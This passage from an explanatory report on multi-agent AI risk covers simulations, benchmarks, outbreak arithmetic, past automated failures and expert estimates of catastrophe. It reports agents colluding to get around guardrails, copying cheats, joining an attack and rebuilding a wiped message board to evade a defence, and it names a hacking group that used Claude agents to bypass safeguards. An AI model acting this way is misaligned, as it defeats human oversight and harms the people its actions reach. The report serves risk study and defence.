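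Hyland-Wood and colleagues eliminated the crime by having the software block forbidden actions before they took effect. It stopped 341 attempts in 18 runs. Punishing agents afterwards didn't noticeably change their behaviour. The researchers had designed the blocking system themselves, although they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. The result is also true almost by definition, because an agent can't commit a crime that the software won't carry out. In real use, the hard part is specifying in advance which actions are harmful.

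Emergence AI ran eight more simulations in 2026 to test how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that the agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. How much we can learn about groups from this result depends on whether the same agents respected the restrictions when they were alone.

### Where groups did better

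Some groups of agents do better than agents working separately. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. These agents, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately, each searching an assigned piece of code, found 21.

The comparison is skewed in the group's favour, because the group used about four times as much computing and could search anywhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the places where the separate agents were allowed to look, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find many more than either alone. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise.

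This task suited a group because the agents didn't depend on each other. If one missed a flaw, the others could carry on. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together, their changes often clashed. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 abandoned many of their changes, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's work. Only Sonnet 5 shared work and still got most of it accepted. The games were poor in every case.

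A design can both improve useful work and make harm more likely. In the coding tests by Hagag and colleagues, the design that checked each step completed 70% of ordinary tasks and 25% of harmful ones, compared with 58% and 9% for the lone agent. A developer who measured only performance on ordinary tasks would have chosen the design that checked each step.

### Do simulations predict what happens in real use?

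The biggest reason to doubt the results from the simulated towns is that agents were assigned roles. Language models are good at playing characters, and a model told to provoke conflict may do so because it is playing that role. Few companies would give such a role to an agent that books dinners or repairs software. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how often real agents would become violent or criminal, although they may still show which safeguards work when an agent misbehaves.

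Experiments that give agents ordinary work are more convincing. Vaid's agents had no characters to play, and they shared a record of their teammates' code, much as a real team of coding agents would. The results also resemble what happened in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack after a few had shown that it worked. But Vaid published in November, after the attack, so the results did not predict it.

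Other experiments have real counterparts too. Anthropic based its test of conflicting instructions on behaviour it had already seen in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used several Claude agents to get around the model's safeguards, in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hagag and colleagues measured this kind of failure. The foundation also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which separate instances of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories.

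Simulations could overstate or understate the risk of group failures. Most use copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more in their behavior because they will have different backgrounds. That should make identical mistakes less common. But real-world agents also encounter unfamiliar agents whose owners and purposes are unknown, and few experiments include such encounters.

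In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos* studied agents under more realistic conditions, with lasting memory, messaging channels and working tools. It sorted what happened into 16 cases, of which eight were harmful, four concerned the agents' community and four were defensive. Such cases can show that something is possible, but not how common it is.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, has agents that belong to many different people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes it among the real communities in which to monitor agents for risks. However, it is hard to establish what causes the agents' behavior there. An observer who sees a thousand agents repeat the same strange idea may not know what their owners told them to do, and can't rerun the week without the other agents for comparison.

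Replaying real incidents could combine the advantages of both approaches. Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention replays of the UK institute's incident, in which the original model began the attack 83% of the time and newer Claude models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Researchers could also replay a recorded group episode after removing some of the agents or hiding their messages. If the remaining agents then behaved well, the group would be the likely cause of the bad behavior.

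### How well safety benchmarks cover groups

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems. One of their ten risk categories is for groups of agents, and it covers collusion, cascading failures, information leaks between agents and poor coordination.

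They found that the benchmarks touch on many risks but often not in much depth, so a count of how many cover a subject can be misleading. The benchmarks also focus more on outside threats, such as hostile text, than on problems that start with the agents. That focus fits the spread of hostile input fairly well but fits Vaid's copied cheats badly, because those need no attacker.

Even for single agents, the choice of benchmark can change which models look safest. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, and the four rankings agreed only slightly, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). None of the benchmarks tested the risks of groups. A good score on one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of safety, and even weaker evidence about how a model will behave among other agents.

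Hagag and colleagues had to adapt three benchmarks that other researchers designed for single agents, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Thinker to Society* that existing security methods don't deal with the risks that arise when agents coordinate or pass problems to each other.

The difficulty is partly that there are too many possible groups to test. Ten models can form 715 different teams of four, if a team may contain several copies of the same model, and each team could use many designs and instructions. But a benchmark could cover a good deal by running each task with a lone agent, a lone agent that sees another agent's successful cheat, and a live group. Comparing the first two would show the effect of seeing the cheat, and comparing the last two would show what the live group adds.

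## Could a failure among agents become a global catastrophe?

The group failures that researchers have documented did little lasting damage. Copied cheats spoiled some test results, and even the July attack on Hugging Face caused minimal economic loss. To become a global catastrophe, a failure would have to spread faster than people could stop it and do harm that they couldn't quickly repair. Fast spread looks quite achievable, but lasting harm on that scale is much harder to cause. Even Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage falls well short of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

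### How a failure spreads

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. For agents, R is the average number of other agents each failing agent affects.

Suppose a dinner agent starts sending a garbled message that can make other agents fail and pass it on. Each failing agent contacts 20 others, and each of those has a 4% chance of failing too. R is then 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first failure causes 0.8 more on average, those cause 0.64, and the numbers keep shrinking. The average total, including the first agent, is

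1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If the chance is 6% instead of 4%, R is 1.2 and each generation of failures is larger than the last. The newest generation reaches 1,000 failures after about 38 steps, when roughly 6,000 agents have failed in total. At R = 3, reaching 1,000 takes about 7 steps.

Testing can easily miss the difference between 4% and 6%. A developer would need nearly 2,000 trials at each rate to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Yet an increase from 4% to 6% can turn a nuisance that dies out into an outbreak.

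Luck also affects whether a failure spreads widely. If each agent has 20 contacts and a 6% chance of passing the failure to each one, about two-thirds of outbreaks that start from one agent still die out, because the first few agents happen not to affect anyone. But if ten agents fail separately, there is about a 98% chance that at least one outbreak takes off. A company that has seen a few failures die out therefore can't conclude that R is below 1.

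The average number of contacts can also be misleading. Suppose 95 of every 100 agents have 10 contacts each, and the other five, which might work for big booking sites, have 210 each. The average is still 20. But a spreading failure is much more likely to reach a busy agent, and then has 210 ways out. Weighted by how often a failure would arrive at each kind of agent, the average is 115 contacts:

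(95 × 10² + 5 × 210²) / (100 × 20) = 115

At a 4% chance per contact, R is 4.6 instead of 0.8. Protecting only the five busy agents would reduce R to about 0.2.

This arithmetic describes the early part of an outbreak. Growth slows later as failing agents increasingly contact others that have already failed. The arithmetic also doesn't fit every kind of failure. Darius and colleagues stress that systemic risks depend on the domain, and suggest that pandemics and computer viruses might be the only two that share this structure. Garbled messages and hijacked agents spread in much the same way, but a market crash or a shared faulty update works differently.

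### Steps and human response times

R determines how many steps an outbreak needs, but the minutes or hours people have to respond also depend on how long each step takes.

| Length of one step | Time until 1,000 new failures at R = 1.2 | At R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 38 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 minute | 38 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 hour | About a day and a half | 7 hours |
| 1 day | Over five weeks | A week |

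An engineer on call might need an hour to notice an alert, find the cause and get permission to switch something off. If each step takes a minute and R is 1.2, the newest generation would by then be about 56,000 agents, assuming that many were within reach. If the engineer needed only half an hour, it would be about 240. This difference is a strong argument for deciding in advance who may shut agents down. If each step takes a day, the extra half hour hardly matters.

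The main July message board gives a rough idea of a real growth rate. It drew 53 agents within three hours, doubling about every half hour. At that rate it would have reached 1,200 agents in under six hours, but it took about five days, probably because many of the agents never found the board. Hugging Face locked the attackers out about two days after they first reached its private data. That was fast enough to limit the damage, but would have been far too slow if growth had continued at the initial rate.

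### What lowers R

R is a product, so anything that lowers one of its factors lowers the whole.

Diversity in the models that agents run reduces the share of contacts that can fail in the same way. If a failure affects only agents that run one particular model, and a third of each agent's contacts run it, then R, the average number of agents to which each failed agent spreads the failure, falls by two-thirds. An R of 1.2 becomes 0.4 and the outbreak dies out, but an R of 3 becomes 1, the threshold above which an outbreak can grow.

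Patching makes agents immune, and an outbreak shrinks once the share of patched agents exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of agents each compromised agent would infect if none were patched. That share is about 17% when R is 1.2 and 67% when R is 3. A developer that hosts its own model could in principle repair every agent that uses it within minutes. Nobody can do this for downloaded models, because each operator has to install the repair. Relying on a few hosted models makes a shared failure more likely but also easier to correct.

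Disconnecting agents reduces the number of contacts each one has. If the chance of transmission is 6% per contact, going from 20 contacts to 16 brings R below 1. If the chance is 15%, R is 3 with 20 contacts, and each agent can have no more than six if R is to fall below 1. That limit would severely restrict businesses that deploy agents to deal with other companies.

No single measure has to do all the work. Suppose R is 3, half of an agent's contacts run an unaffected model, operators have patched 30% of the rest, and everyone cuts a fifth of their connections. R becomes

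3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.84

None of these measures would have stopped the outbreak alone.

The comparison with disease fails if agents look for ways around the defence, because a virus doesn't search for a new route when an airport closes. In July, OpenAI's agents soon replaced the message board that the company had wiped. R can therefore rise again after a defence has worked, so operators have to keep measuring it.

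### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems have already caused damage faster than people could respond. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

Investors were already nervous when a large investment fund began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but they were mostly passing the same ones around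 and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Prices of individual shares remained erratic for a while. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

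A market of modern agents could fail in much the same way. The programs each followed their own rules and affected each other through a shared environment, in a feedback loop that ran far too fast for people to meet and agree on a response. Critch and Russell credit people with stepping in to reverse the damage, but the first safeguard to take effect was automatic, and it worked because someone had installed it beforehand.

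The pause worked partly because one exchange controlled trading in the contract and could stop it for everyone. No single organization has that control over agents that send emails, move money and edit files across thousands of companies. The trading programs also didn't try to get around the pause, whereas an agent trying to finish its task might. And exchanges can cancel a share trade much more easily than a hospital can undo a wrong treatment.

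The crash is also an imperfect example of unintended harm. US authorities later charged a British trader with placing large fake orders that contributed to the imbalance that day, and the trader pleaded guilty in 2016. The orders may have made the market more fragile, but the loop between the programs still caused much of the damage.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. According to Microsoft, about 8.5 million of them crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many essential services relied on them. The outage affected airlines, hospitals, financial companies, news outlets and government offices, according to ABC News.

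CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Repairs took much longer, because many of the crashed computers couldn't download the corrected version and someone had to restart them by hand. The company reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the update.

No computer infected another, so R was zero. The machines crashed in a correlated failure because they all received the same faulty file. Separating them would not have helped. Better testing, sending the update to a few machines first, and not running the same software everywhere would have. The same would apply if a developer released a faulty new version of a model to millions of agents at once.

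Failing agents could be easier or harder to deal with than the crashed computers. A developer that hosts the model can restore the old version remotely. But a faulty agent, unlike a crashed computer, may go on paying invoices, changing records and replying to customers. People would then have to work out which payments and records were wrong, even after the old version was restored. That could take much longer than restarting a machine, especially if nobody noticed the fault for a month.

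Both events ended quickly because they left the real economy intact, including its companies, power stations and aircraft, and because people knew roughly what a normal share price or a working computer looked like.

### How far the predicted damage falls short

In 2024, Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that CrowdStrike's update had cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion in direct losses. Worldwide losses must have been larger. But a disaster a thousand times as costly as the Parametrix estimate would still fall short of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as clearly enough for a global catastrophe.

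| Loss | Amount | Share of 10 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, largest US companies only | $5.4 billion | 0.05% |
| Lowest loss that counts as "catastrophic" in the survey by Saeri and colleagues | $100 billion | 1% |
| An illustrative figure within Amodei's forecast | $500 billion | 5% |

Amodei's swarm would therefore count as a catastrophe in the expert survey but not clearly as a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Cirkovic's sense. Saeri and colleagues originally set the survey's threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

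Whether a failure becomes a global catastrophe depends on how long people go without things they need, so a large initial financial loss isn't enough. The flash crash wiped more than a trillion dollars off share prices, a tenth of the threshold, but most of that value came back the same afternoon.

The world produces goods and services worth very roughly 120 trillion dollars a year, or about a third of a trillion a day. To lose 10 trillion, it would have to stop work for a month or lose a tenth of its output for about ten months. The COVID-19 pandemic cost more than 12 trillion dollars in lost output by the International Monetary Fund's estimates, and the World Health Organization attributes about 15 million excess deaths to its first two years. But the pandemic disrupted nearly every country for many months. A failure among agents would have to cause similar disruption, even with people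 working hard to restore normal life.

### What would have to last

A power failure is the most obvious route to lasting harm, because water pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and payments all depend on electricity. Darius and colleagues imagine a blackout in an AI-run grid and write that it could bring a functioning society to a complete halt. Engineers might restore supply within days if software had only disconnected the power stations, but if the failure had physically damaged large transformers, manufacturers could need more than a year to replace some of them. A global catastrophe by this route would probably require physical damage in several countries at once, but countries run their grids with different equipment and rules.

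Food and water supplies could fail without a blackout. Many shops keep only a few days' stock and rely on software to order more. If most wholesalers used agents that run on the same model, and that model began to forecast demand wrongly, shelves could empty in some cities while food rotted in others. But people can still drive lorries and count boxes without AI agents, so the failure would last only if companies had dismissed the staff who knew how to do this work or had no records to work from. The danger would grow as businesses relied more on agents.

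A loss of payments is similar. Banks keep backups, and a bank that has only gone offline can come back. False records are worse than missing ones because, if agents had altered account balances undetected for weeks, the recent backups would contain the errors too, and all the banks would have to agree on who owed what.

Military escalation is different because the original failure could be small. Some agents already advise military commanders. If one country's agents mistook an accidental power outage for an attack and recommended a response, and the other side's agents treated that response as the start of a war, a few hours of lost power could lead to millions of deaths. An expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues warned that AI failures in national security could "trigger cascading geopolitical consequences".

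People have stopped such a sequence before. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming US missiles was a false alarm. Governments can preserve the chance for a person to intervene by requiring human approval for any use of force, but the approval does little good if that person has 30 seconds to decide and only the agents' own summary to go on.

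Each of these routes depends at least as much on the system that fails as on the agents. Manual controls and good backups could limit the damage from even a very capable swarm, but a mediocre one could do a great deal of damage in a country where nobody remembers how to run things without the agents.

### Several crises at once

A failure could also do lasting harm by coinciding with other problems, a possibility Bales (2025) explores in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to cause much more total harm than they would have caused separately.

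The argument has three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, accidents and lower wages. The second is that these harms will make one another much worse, and the third is that the combined result will be bad enough to cause or amount to a catastrophe.

A cyberattack on hospitals is worse during an epidemic, and both are worse if people distrust official advice because of false information. Bales also points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause more harm overall if its rare mistakes bring down a whole connected system instead of one part.

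Suppose, for illustration, that each crisis would cost $500 billion on its own. Two would cost $1 trillion, so their interaction would have to add another $9 trillion to reach the $10 trillion threshold, which is hard to believe. Five would cost $2.5 trillion and form ten pairs, so each pair's interaction would have to add only $750 billion. Several moderate crises could therefore reach the threshold more easily than two could, but five are unlikely to happen together unless they share a cause.

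If interacting agents in banks, hospitals and electricity companies run on the same few models, a single flaw could start several crises in the same week. The engineers and officials who would normally help with one crisis would be busy with the others. A shared flaw seems a more plausible cause of simultaneous crises than several unrelated failures.

But Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely. Bales mostly sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence, which a fair estimate of the probability would have to include.

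The paper also sets a higher threshold by considering only existential catastrophes. It excludes the most alarming swarms by assuming that people remain in charge of a world with many centres of power, that change is slow enough for them to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no agent pursues a goal without limit. Under these assumptions, a polycrisis could arise from ordinary failures that hit a society already in trouble, without a revolt by agents or a takeover of the internet.

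### Are agents capable enough?

Clark describes an analysis by Ord in which ten times as many agents have only three to five times the effect. If that ratio holds with each further tenfold increase, a thousand times as many agents would have only about 30 to 125 times the effect.

A million agents could do about 40 to 160 times as much work as the roughly 700 in the July attack if the pattern held that far, which is a huge extrapolation. Even 160 times the economic damage of that attack would be far less than 10 trillion dollars. More agents alone probably won't produce a global catastrophe. The individual agents would have to become much more capable or reach targets far more important than Hugging Face.

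This calculation could underestimate the danger in two ways. First, Ord's figures concern agents that work together on a problem and get in each other's way. A thousand agents attacking a thousand unconnected companies wouldn't interfere with each other, so the damage could grow almost in proportion to their number. Second, damage isn't proportional to the amount of work done, since one agent that finds a flaw in software used by every bank could do more harm than a million that find nothing.

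The result also worried Ord because he had hoped for more severe diminishing returns, which would have made an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, less likely. Clark thinks returns could get even better as developers learn how to make agents cooperate. But Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will greatly increase what AI can do. If Naam is right, the takeover scenarios become less plausible, but a swarm could still overload a payment system without being superintelligent.

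The best outside evidence about current models comes from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

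This is reassuring about July 2026 but much less so about later years. A limit on capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, whereas good alignment or reliable safeguards might protect them for longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

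The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much better access for a second review, published in November, on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, its limited capability may not protect us for long.

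Both reviews cover only one company's models. A failure among many companies' agents would also depend on how those agents were connected and what people had allowed them to control, neither of which a single developer can assess.

### How likely do experts think it is?

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, which ran from September to November 2025, included multi-agent risks as one of its 24 categories. The category covers conflict and collusion among agents, cascading failures, selection pressures and new security weaknesses.

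The experts didn't place multi-agent risks among the five most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when all 272 experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

The experts ranked multi-agent risks lower but didn't dismiss them. Even if governments and companies adopted practical, affordable safeguards, the experts gave every category at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Only five categories stayed above 10%, and multi-agent risks weren't among them, so their average estimate with safeguards was between 5% and 10%. It was presumably higher without safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes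 that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

"Catastrophic" here could mean a loss of $100 billion, though, and the probability of losing $10 trillion must be much lower. If the experts' figure was 7%, and the chance of a loss falls tenfold each time the loss becomes ten times larger, the chance of a $10 trillion loss would be about 0.07%. If the chance fell only threefold each time, it would be about 0.8%. Nobody knows which pattern is closer for AI agents. The experts may also have had other kinds of catastrophe in mind, such as a million deaths or the collapse of democracy.

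The survey probably overestimates the risk in some respects. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events. Worried experts may also have been more likely to volunteer. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a far worse disaster, one that kills around 800 million people.

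It could also underestimate the risk, because the experts answered before the incidents of 2026 and because the categories overlap. One participant called multi-agent systems "a catalyst of other risks" more than a separate danger. An expert who expected swarms mainly to worsen cyberattacks might have counted that harm under cyberattacks, which ranked near the top. The low rank of multi-agent risks is therefore only weak evidence that interactions among agents matter less than the higher-ranked dangers.
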